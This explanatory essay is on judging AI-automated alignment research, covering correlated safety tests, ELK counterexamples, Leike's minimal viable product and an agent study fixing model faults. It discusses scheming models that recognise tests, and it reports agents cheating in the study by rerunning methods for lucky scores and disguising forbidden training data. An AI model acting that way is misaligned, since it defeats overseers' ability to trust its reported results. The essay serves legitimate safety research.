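A safety case also becomes harder to judge when AI systems do most of the research behind it. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The current agent, Agent N, works with human researchers to study how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2, and people do less of the work with each generation.

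The assessment has to show a low risk and be *calibrated*, meaning that about 99% of systems given a 99% chance of being safe turn out to be safe. Even a small chance of error in each assessment adds up over many generations.

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on one way the plan can go wrong, in which the researchers fail to find a way to align Agent N+1 but are confident that they have succeeded. The researchers would then deploy a misaligned system, whereas they could wait if they knew they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the case in which the researchers know they have failed, as well as the possibility that Agent 0 is scheming from the start and sabotages the research.

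Bowkis and colleagues think such false confidence is likely because much alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard for a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and new theories corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar mistake, because it could lead them to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

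Two tasks of this kind matter most for the assessment:

1. *Measuring what people care about.* Nobody can safely put Agent N+1 in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and judge how much these reveal about alignment.
2. *Combining correlated evidence.* An assessment draws on many studies, and their errors may have a common cause. Every study can be sound within its stated uncertainty and the overall conclusion can still be badly wrong.

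Human researchers face both difficulties too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research done by AI are likely to be harder to spot.

1. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they miss.
2. Agents may make mistakes that no human would. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the tested model that it is in a test. Reviewers could easily fix this but might not think to look for it, and an agent could give the test away through subtler clues.
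3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so many of them may make the same mistake. A hundred human researchers have more varied backgrounds than a hundred copies of one model.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers have to work faster, and they have more studies among which to look for hidden connections.
5. A method for aligning a superintelligence may rest on concepts that people can't follow, in which case they can't find its errors at all.

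None of this requires an agent to want the research to fail. A team could verify that its AI researchers aren't scheming and still receive a dangerously wrong assessment from them. That weakens the suggestion that someone could solve the problem by first building a trustworthy PhD-level researcher, since an honest researcher and its reviewers can still be wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such work. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns from a faulty standard. Developers could also split a hard question into easier ones, as in debate. Some of the easier questions would still need judgement, and existing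 methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

### Ten tests with one shared flaw

Correlation between tests can greatly affect how strong their combined evidence is. Suppose that an aligned system always passes each of ten tests, and that a misaligned system passes each one with probability 1/3. If the tests are independent, a misaligned system passes all ten with probability (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. Ten passes therefore favour alignment by 59,049 to 1, far more than the ratio of about 43 that the team in the earlier deployment example needed.

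Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets every system pass. Perhaps they all run in surroundings that a capable model recognises. The probability that a misaligned system passes all ten is now

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (1/3)^10 ≈ 0.05002.

Ten passes therefore favour alignment by only about 20 to 1. A team that started at 70% would reach odds of about 47 to 1, or a 98% probability of alignment. Deploying would still have an expected value of about −1.1, so the team should wait. If the team had treated the tests as independent, it would have calculated odds of about 138,000 to 1 and deployed.

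Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps. Even a thousand passes can't favour alignment by more than 20 to 1, because there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a misaligned system pass them all. To reach 43 to 1, the team must reduce that chance to about 2.3%.

It could also use more varied tests. Suppose that five of the ten tests observe behaviour and the other five examine the network's internal workings. Each group has an independent 5% chance of a flaw shared by all its tests. A misaligned system passes one group with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/3)^5, or about 0.054, and both groups with probability 0.0029. Ten passes now favour alignment by about 344 to 1.

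It is hard to know that the chance of a flaw in the tests is 5% rather than 1% or 30%. The ten passes provide little reassurance, since flawed tests would also produce them. In this example, they raise the probability of a flaw slightly, from 5% to about 7%. A better check is to build a deliberately misaligned system and see whether the tests catch it. But if the flaw is that capable models recognise the tests, a weaker model built for this check may fail them, making the tests look sound.

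Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case with ten research papers, each of which gives evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and the theory is wrong, they may all fail. Also, if Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

Finance had a similar problem before 2008, when analysts estimated how likely mortgages were to default together using data from years in which house prices had only risen. Their models could fit those years well, but when prices fell across the country, many mortgages defaulted together. A better formula for combining the estimates might not have helped, because they all came from the same favourable period.

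Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would then try to predict the original findings from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies had kept. People would have fewer studies to read and fewer connections to trace. A flaw in the original findings could still carry over, since this test measures only how well the new studies reproduce those findings.

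### Discounting research that people don't trust

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people won't be so easily misled, because they already give less weight to work from sources they don't fully trust. If AI systems produce millions of papers of uncertain quality, researchers may give them only as much weight as a few thousand human-written papers and change their opinions little. The main harm would then be wasted effort, and researchers who failed would usually know it.

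That is plausible as a general habit, but people who discount each piece of evidence separately can still be far too confident in the total. Suppose the team distrusts its ten tests and counts each pass as favouring alignment by only 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Ten passes still come to 1,024 to 1, which is about fifty times too high if the true ratio is 20 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, the team would have to count each pass as only about 1.35 to 1. Staying close to earlier opinions also protects only people who started out cautious.

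Another reply is that the paper considers too modest a use of AI. AI systems might develop a whole theory of intelligent systems, with new concepts and a formal language, instead of testing one generation after another, and do centuries of human work in years. If this produced a theorem about alignment, people could check the proof by machine and would depend much less on combining uncertain studies. They would still have to judge whether the theory described real systems and whether it defined alignment correctly. Both are fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and they would be harder if the concepts were new to everyone judging them.

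Engineers who test self-driving cars and other machines take the more practical approach of measuring *coverage*, the share of relevant situations their tests include, and searching for kinds of situation nobody had thought of. This replaces one vague judgement about whether a system behaves acceptably with many smaller measurements. When they find a new type of failure, they can add an ordinary test for it. For the honest assistant, they might vary the user's age, language, illness and state of mind, and check that its answers stay honest across the combinations. However, coverage can't show that a proxy measures the right thing, and it doesn't remove correlations between studies. It also helps little with a system that behaves differently because it is being measured, since all the test situations then share a feature that real use lacks.

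## How alignment research should be judged

Someone who thinks that solving alignment includes verifying the solution can still value research that does neither. Wiles had done remarkable mathematics before he closed the gap in his proof. But funders and laboratories have to choose between unfinished projects, and the forum participant's standard suggests that they should credit a proposal only if it comes with a way to check it. How much research this rule would exclude depends on how people can check different kinds of research.

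### Three ways of checking research

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number goes up. For example, a team might train a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes, then check whether its score on a benchmark for flattery improves.

Other research is what Carlsmith calls normal science. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits other data, and what the explanation predicts. No single score answers these questions, but physicists and biologists have a good record of settling them, because they can run further experiments and check each other's mathematics. Much alignment research works this way too. For example, a team might train a model to have a hidden goal and test whether another team's tools can find it.

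Conceptual research is research that people can't test with experiments or formal methods before they need to rely on it, so they can only judge it by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith, a philosopher, considers the human record at this fairly weak, since disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics can last indefinitely. In alignment, he counts work on new threats, overall strategies and safety cases as conceptual, along with the early proposals for debate. Einstein's theory of relativity wouldn't count, although it was a great conceptual advance, because it made predictions that others could test.

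Carlsmith argues that research of the first two kinds can help with conceptual research. Developers would start by automating experimental work, which people can check fairly well. This would give them a large supply of AI researchers, which they could use to test methods of judging research. The AI researchers could measure how often human judges reach the right answer after hearing two AIs debate, or how models trained on tasks that people can check behave on other tasks. People would then judge conceptual work using the methods that had done best.

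The last step is the weak point. To measure whether debate helps judges, researchers need questions with known answers, and conceptual questions rarely have them. Someone still has to decide by reasoning whether a new theory of AI motives is similar enough to the questions in the experiments for their results to apply. Carlsmith accepts that such methods may not help much. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, even if they listened to AIs debate it. His plan reduces, but doesn't eliminate, what people have to settle by argument alone.

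### Proposing a method and trying to break it

Some conceptual work has a demanding test. Christiano alternates between proposing a way to train an AI and looking for a plausible story in which the trained AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. If the story is consistent and contradicts nothing he knows about the world, he rejects the proposal and looks for another, even if the story is unlikely. This test is often faster than running experiments, and it can be applied to AI systems nobody has built yet.

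The stories need checking as well. In one of Christiano's, an AI predicted the world by simulating it in complete physical detail. He realised this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the same problem arose in his more realistic version, in which the AI merely thinks in terms that people find unfamiliar.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applied this method to an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, although people watching the video would see nothing wrong. The problem is to get the AI to report what it knows. One round of proposals and counterexamples runs as follows:

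1. *Proposal.* Train a "reporter", an added component that reads the AI's internal model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Use cases where people know the answer, and reward the reporter for giving it.
2. *Counterexample.* The reporter learns to predict what a person watching the video would say. This earns full marks in training, because in those cases the person is right. When a thief fools the camera, the reporter says that the diamond is safe.
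3. *Revised proposal.* Have experts with better tools label harder cases, including some in which they can tell that somebody has tampered with the camera.
4. *Counterexample.* The reporter learns to predict the experts, and gives the wrong answer whenever the tampering is too subtle for them.

The counterexamples show that the training would reward a neural network equally for predicting people and for telling the truth, so a developer who relies on this training needs some other reason to expect the truth. They don't show that a real network would learn to predict people.

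The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced this work in *ARC's first technical report* (2021), which described the main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard. ARC did not present any of it as a solution. It then paid other people for proposals it knew how to break. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, four people received between $1,000 and $5,000 for proposals they had already made. ARC published counterexamples to these, and later entrants had to address them to be eligible, so the same idea couldn't earn money twice.

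### What it means to survive

A proposal might survive such a search because it has no flaw or because nobody was clever enough to find one. Christiano acknowledges this, and hopes to find a proposal for which he and others can't think of a plausible failure. He put the chance of finding such a proposal at 25–50%. At best, he expects some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break the proposal, not a proof of safety.

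The value of those years depends on how good the critics are. If half of all proposals are sound, and critics find the flaw in 90% of the others, the odds that a surviving proposal is sound are 10 to 1, or about 91%. Those odds would be an excellent reason to fund experiments, but the team in the earlier deployment example needed odds above 100 to 1. A second, equally good group of critics could raise the odds to 100 to 1, but only if it missed flaws independently of the first group. Critics who share a background may all overlook the same flaw, as mathematicians did for eleven years with Kempe's proof.

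The standard can also be too strict. One far-fetched story of how a method could fail is enough to reject it, even if it would have worked on every AI anyone actually built. Christiano accepts this drawback because he wants a method that works however neural networks turn out to behave. A funder with less ambitious aims might reasonably support a method he rejected.

Christiano expects that even if a method holds up on paper, researchers would still have to measure how well it works on real models, and that this would take far more effort than the theory. They might also find failures that nobody had imagined.

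### A minimal viable product

Leike proposed a less ambitious goal, which he called a minimal viable product for alignment, after the term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Researchers would build an AI aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, and use it to help align more capable systems. The AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, use the open internet or tell people everything it knew. Leike wondered what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future language model would look like.

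This became the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's aim as building a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that companies with such plans are admitting defeat, because they are relying on a new technique to solve a problem they don't think they can solve themselves.

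Carlsmith has a good answer to the charge of defeat. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so anyone who could build one could also build Leike's minimal product. The minimal product is therefore no harder to build, and it may be much easier because a weaker system might be enough. But his answer concerns only whether people can build such a system, and they also have to recognise good research when the system produces it.

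Like Byrnes, Leike argued that this requirement applies to every plan, because people also have to recognise good proposals from human researchers before adopting them. A commenter replied that the greater danger is adopting a bad proposal, because informal arguments convince people too easily.

The commenter's example was AES, a widely used encryption method. Cryptographers had to learn which attacks a good cipher must resist, and the commenter guessed that this took perhaps ten times as much effort as designing AES. Even now, nobody has proved AES secure. Alignment researchers are much earlier in learning what can go wrong, so a proposal that convinces them today has passed a weaker test than AES did.

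Another participant illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Of all possible texts of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that would look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A promising text chosen at random then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. Drawing a million (about 2^20) raises the chance of finding a correct one only to about 1 in 2^80. Choosing the most convincing of the million doesn't help, because they are all convincing.

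Christiano pointed out that the same arithmetic would also count against human researchers, who write only a few of the many texts that would look promising. It leaves out how a proposal is produced, and a person honestly trying to solve the problem doesn't pick at random from everything that would persuade a reviewer. Wentworth replied that people can examine their own thinking, while an AI could more easily invent reasoning for them to follow. The arithmetic is therefore best read as a warning against training an AI only to produce proposals that reviewers like.

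In the same discussion, Leike accepted much of this. He doubted that people could reject every bad proposal without help, and he thought rejecting bad proposals matters more than recognising every good one, since an AI can always produce more. He relied on AI assistants to find the flaws people would miss. The minimal product is a reasonable plan if these assistants work, but somebody first has to show that they work on alignment proposals, and that research also needs to be judged.

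### Automated researchers with a score to improve

By August 2026, automated researchers could already do well when given a reliable score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time. The faults were flattery, compliance with disguised harmful requests, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, cheating on the goal and hidden uncertainty.

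For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a new training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. If training raised a benchmark score from 0.5 to 0.7, it closed 0.2 of a gap of 0.5, or 40%.

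The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent couldn't get a good score by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. With two benchmarks, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two fractions. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on the other would score 20%. If it closed 40% on the first and nothing on the second, it would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 20%.

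Chen and colleagues added several tests that are harder to satisfy by accident:

- For each fault, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults.
- They applied a leading method for each fault to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained.
- They used Petri, the tool from AISI's sabotage tests, to see how the models behaved in open-ended conversations. The trained models did better for almost every fault and length of conversation.

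Improving the score on only one benchmark did not produce results that generalised, which supports using several. The program also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but it could only confidently detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. It therefore accepted methods for all ten faults that made the model worse at following exact instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults.

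A monitor confirmed that agents cheated while working on 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most of these agents reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and a few tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the study reports came from this cheating. But the monitor was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the model can't detect.

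For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written about at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as showing that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. They add that researchers at leading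 laboratories might have done better than the 28 who took part.

A smaller experiment was closer to Leike's plan, because the weaker model worked on the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours its best result scored 65% on a Petri audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the experiment is weaker evidence than the main study, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the same kind of audit used to evaluate its work.

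Chen and colleagues also say that the benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Above all, the study covers only faults that people can already measure, so its results may not carry over to the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### The case for requiring a check

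In Chen and colleagues' study, a check let the agents discard hundreds of weak methods without asking anyone's opinion. This is a strong reason to ask every alignment researcher for a check.

Requiring each alignment proposal to include a way to check whether it worked would expose proposals with little content. For example, someone might propose to train an AI "to care about people". If the author can't describe any result that would show the training had failed, readers can only judge how attractive the idea sounds. Trying to write the check may also show the author that "care" could mean several different things.

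Requiring authors to explain how to test their ideas also gives that work to the people best able to do it. An author who spends a day on the explanation may save each of fifty readers a day of working it out. This matters more when AI can produce proposals faster than people can read them. Chen and colleagues applied a version of this requirement to their own agents. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. A monitor rejected code that differed materially from the description.

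A researcher can satisfy the rule before the check has succeeded. Describing an expensive experiment is enough, even if nobody has funded it yet.

### The case against

A strict rule that every proposal must include a check would steer researchers towards whatever they can already measure. Benchmarks exist for flattery and deception, so a proposal about either can easily meet the rule, but there is no benchmark for whether a system would seize power once it was able to. If funders supported only proposals that met the rule, they might get excellent results on measurable faults without making progress on the most important one.

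Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers gain knowledge, compares them to someone asked to cure a disease that hasn't appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. Experiments on today's AI are still useful, but somebody has to argue that their results will apply to systems that don't exist. Shimi thinks people tend to trust research that looks like ordinary science even when nobody has made that argument, and to dismiss strange-looking research even when its reasoning is good.

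Shimi suggests borrowing methods from theoretical computer science, where people often learn about a hard problem by studying an easier one. For instance, some alignment researchers argue that a powerful AI aiming at an imperfect measure of people's values will end up far from the values themselves. Critics reply that people have no fixed values to measure. Shimi answers that someone who can't run 5 kilometres can't run a marathon either. Likewise, if hitting a fixed target is too hard, hitting a moving one should be at least as hard. His argument includes no experiment, but critics can dispute a specific premise, that a fixed target is the easier case. A rule that accepted only experiments and formal proofs would exclude this argument.

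Wei Dai raises a more troubling objection in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well release it with illegible problems. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that solving legible problems may do little good or even harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

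In a hypothetical case, a company has one visible problem that will take five years to solve and one hidden problem that will take eight. It releases its AI after five years, three years too early. If extra funding solves the visible problem in three years, the release comes five years too early. If somebody instead makes the hidden problem visible, the company waits eight years and releases a safe system.

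That conclusion assumes that the company won't release its system until it has solved the visible problems. One commenter doubted that leaders wait, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their systems despite the problems they can see, then solving those problems makes the release safer without hastening it. According to Dai, Christiano replies that people sometimes have to solve a visible problem to gain the skills for a hidden one. The same commenter also worried that Dai's argument could draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems towards obscure ones that people had neglected for good reasons.

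Dai's examples show why a strict rule would disadvantage this work. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he lists the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Both could matter a great deal, but it isn't clear what experiment would show that anyone had solved either.

Yet Dai's argument also gives a reason to value checks. A new test that reveals a hidden fault makes the fault legible, which by his reasoning is almost as valuable as correcting it. Funders who accept his argument should therefore credit people who create checks at least as much as people whose work passes them. Anthropic makes a similar point on its Alignment Science Blog, saying that few research problems are as important as learning to tell when an alignment process that seems to have succeeded really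 has.

### Asking what would count as a check

A less strict rule would require researchers who publish partial work to say how it could be checked, even if nobody can carry out the check yet. A theorist could name the assumption that would ruin the argument if it were false. Someone who warns of a new danger could describe what evidence to expect if it were real. Shimi similarly says that researchers should make their ways of gaining knowledge explicit.

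The history of debate suggests that the less strict rule would work better than the strict one. In 2018, Irving and his co-authors had a checkable theorem about perfect debaters, but nobody could check their hope that debate would work with human judges. A funder might have rejected the proposal under the strict rule because its most important claim couldn't be checked, but under the less strict rule would have credited the theorem and asked what evidence would count against the hope. Experiments later produced obfuscated arguments, and researchers changed the rules of debate in response.

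The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) more recent plan is a harder case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes tools that would explain the algorithms inside a model during training, flag deception, and let developers train against those flags. Researchers would also estimate mathematically how often a model will cause a catastrophe. They can't check that estimate by waiting for catastrophes, but they could test the estimator on harmless events that happen once in a million runs, if they have enough computing power to count them. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as better or worse, and researchers couldn't test that function this way. A reviewer could therefore support work on the estimator now without accepting that the whole plan would produce an aligned system.

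If proposals must name a result that would count against them, researchers could name useless checks. For example, building a superintelligence and seeing whether it behaves as intended could show that a proposal is wrong, but only when it is too late. A useful check must be able to reveal a failure before anyone depends on the proposal. Some early ideas won't meet this standard because the researchers behind them don't yet understand the problem well enough to say what would refute them. Small grants are a sensible way to support such ideas, and ARC's prizes show that a funder can pay for ideas without claiming they work.

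### The rule applied to a real method

One method from Chen and colleagues' study shows how such a rule would divide credit. The agents looked for a way to make Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, less likely under pressure to output statements it represents as false. Their best method could support several claims, some much stronger than others.

| Claim about the method | Check available | Credit |
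|---|---|---|
| It reduces deception on the benchmarks the agents worked on | Scores from a separate program | Yes |
| The improvement extends beyond those benchmarks | A hidden benchmark and open-ended audits | Yes, for situations like those in the tests |
| It works on larger models | A test on a model 4.5 times as large | Yes, for that model |
| It leaves other abilities intact | Three ability tests that would miss a drop of about 10 points | Only for ruling out a collapse |
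| The improvement survives further training | None yet, but the same tests could be repeated | Not yet |
| The model won't deceive people when it is sure they can't find out | None | No |

Under the strict rule, the method gets credit for the first three claims and part of the fourth. The less strict rule also gives it some credit for the fifth, because a team could train the model on other tasks and run the same tests again. That experiment would be cheap on a model this small, and a funder could ask for it before paying for anything larger.

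Neither rule gives credit for the last claim, the one closest to alignment. Chen and colleagues conclude only that automating research on well-understood faults may soon be practical. Someone who cited their study as evidence that AI can solve alignment would be claiming credit for a check that nobody has designed.
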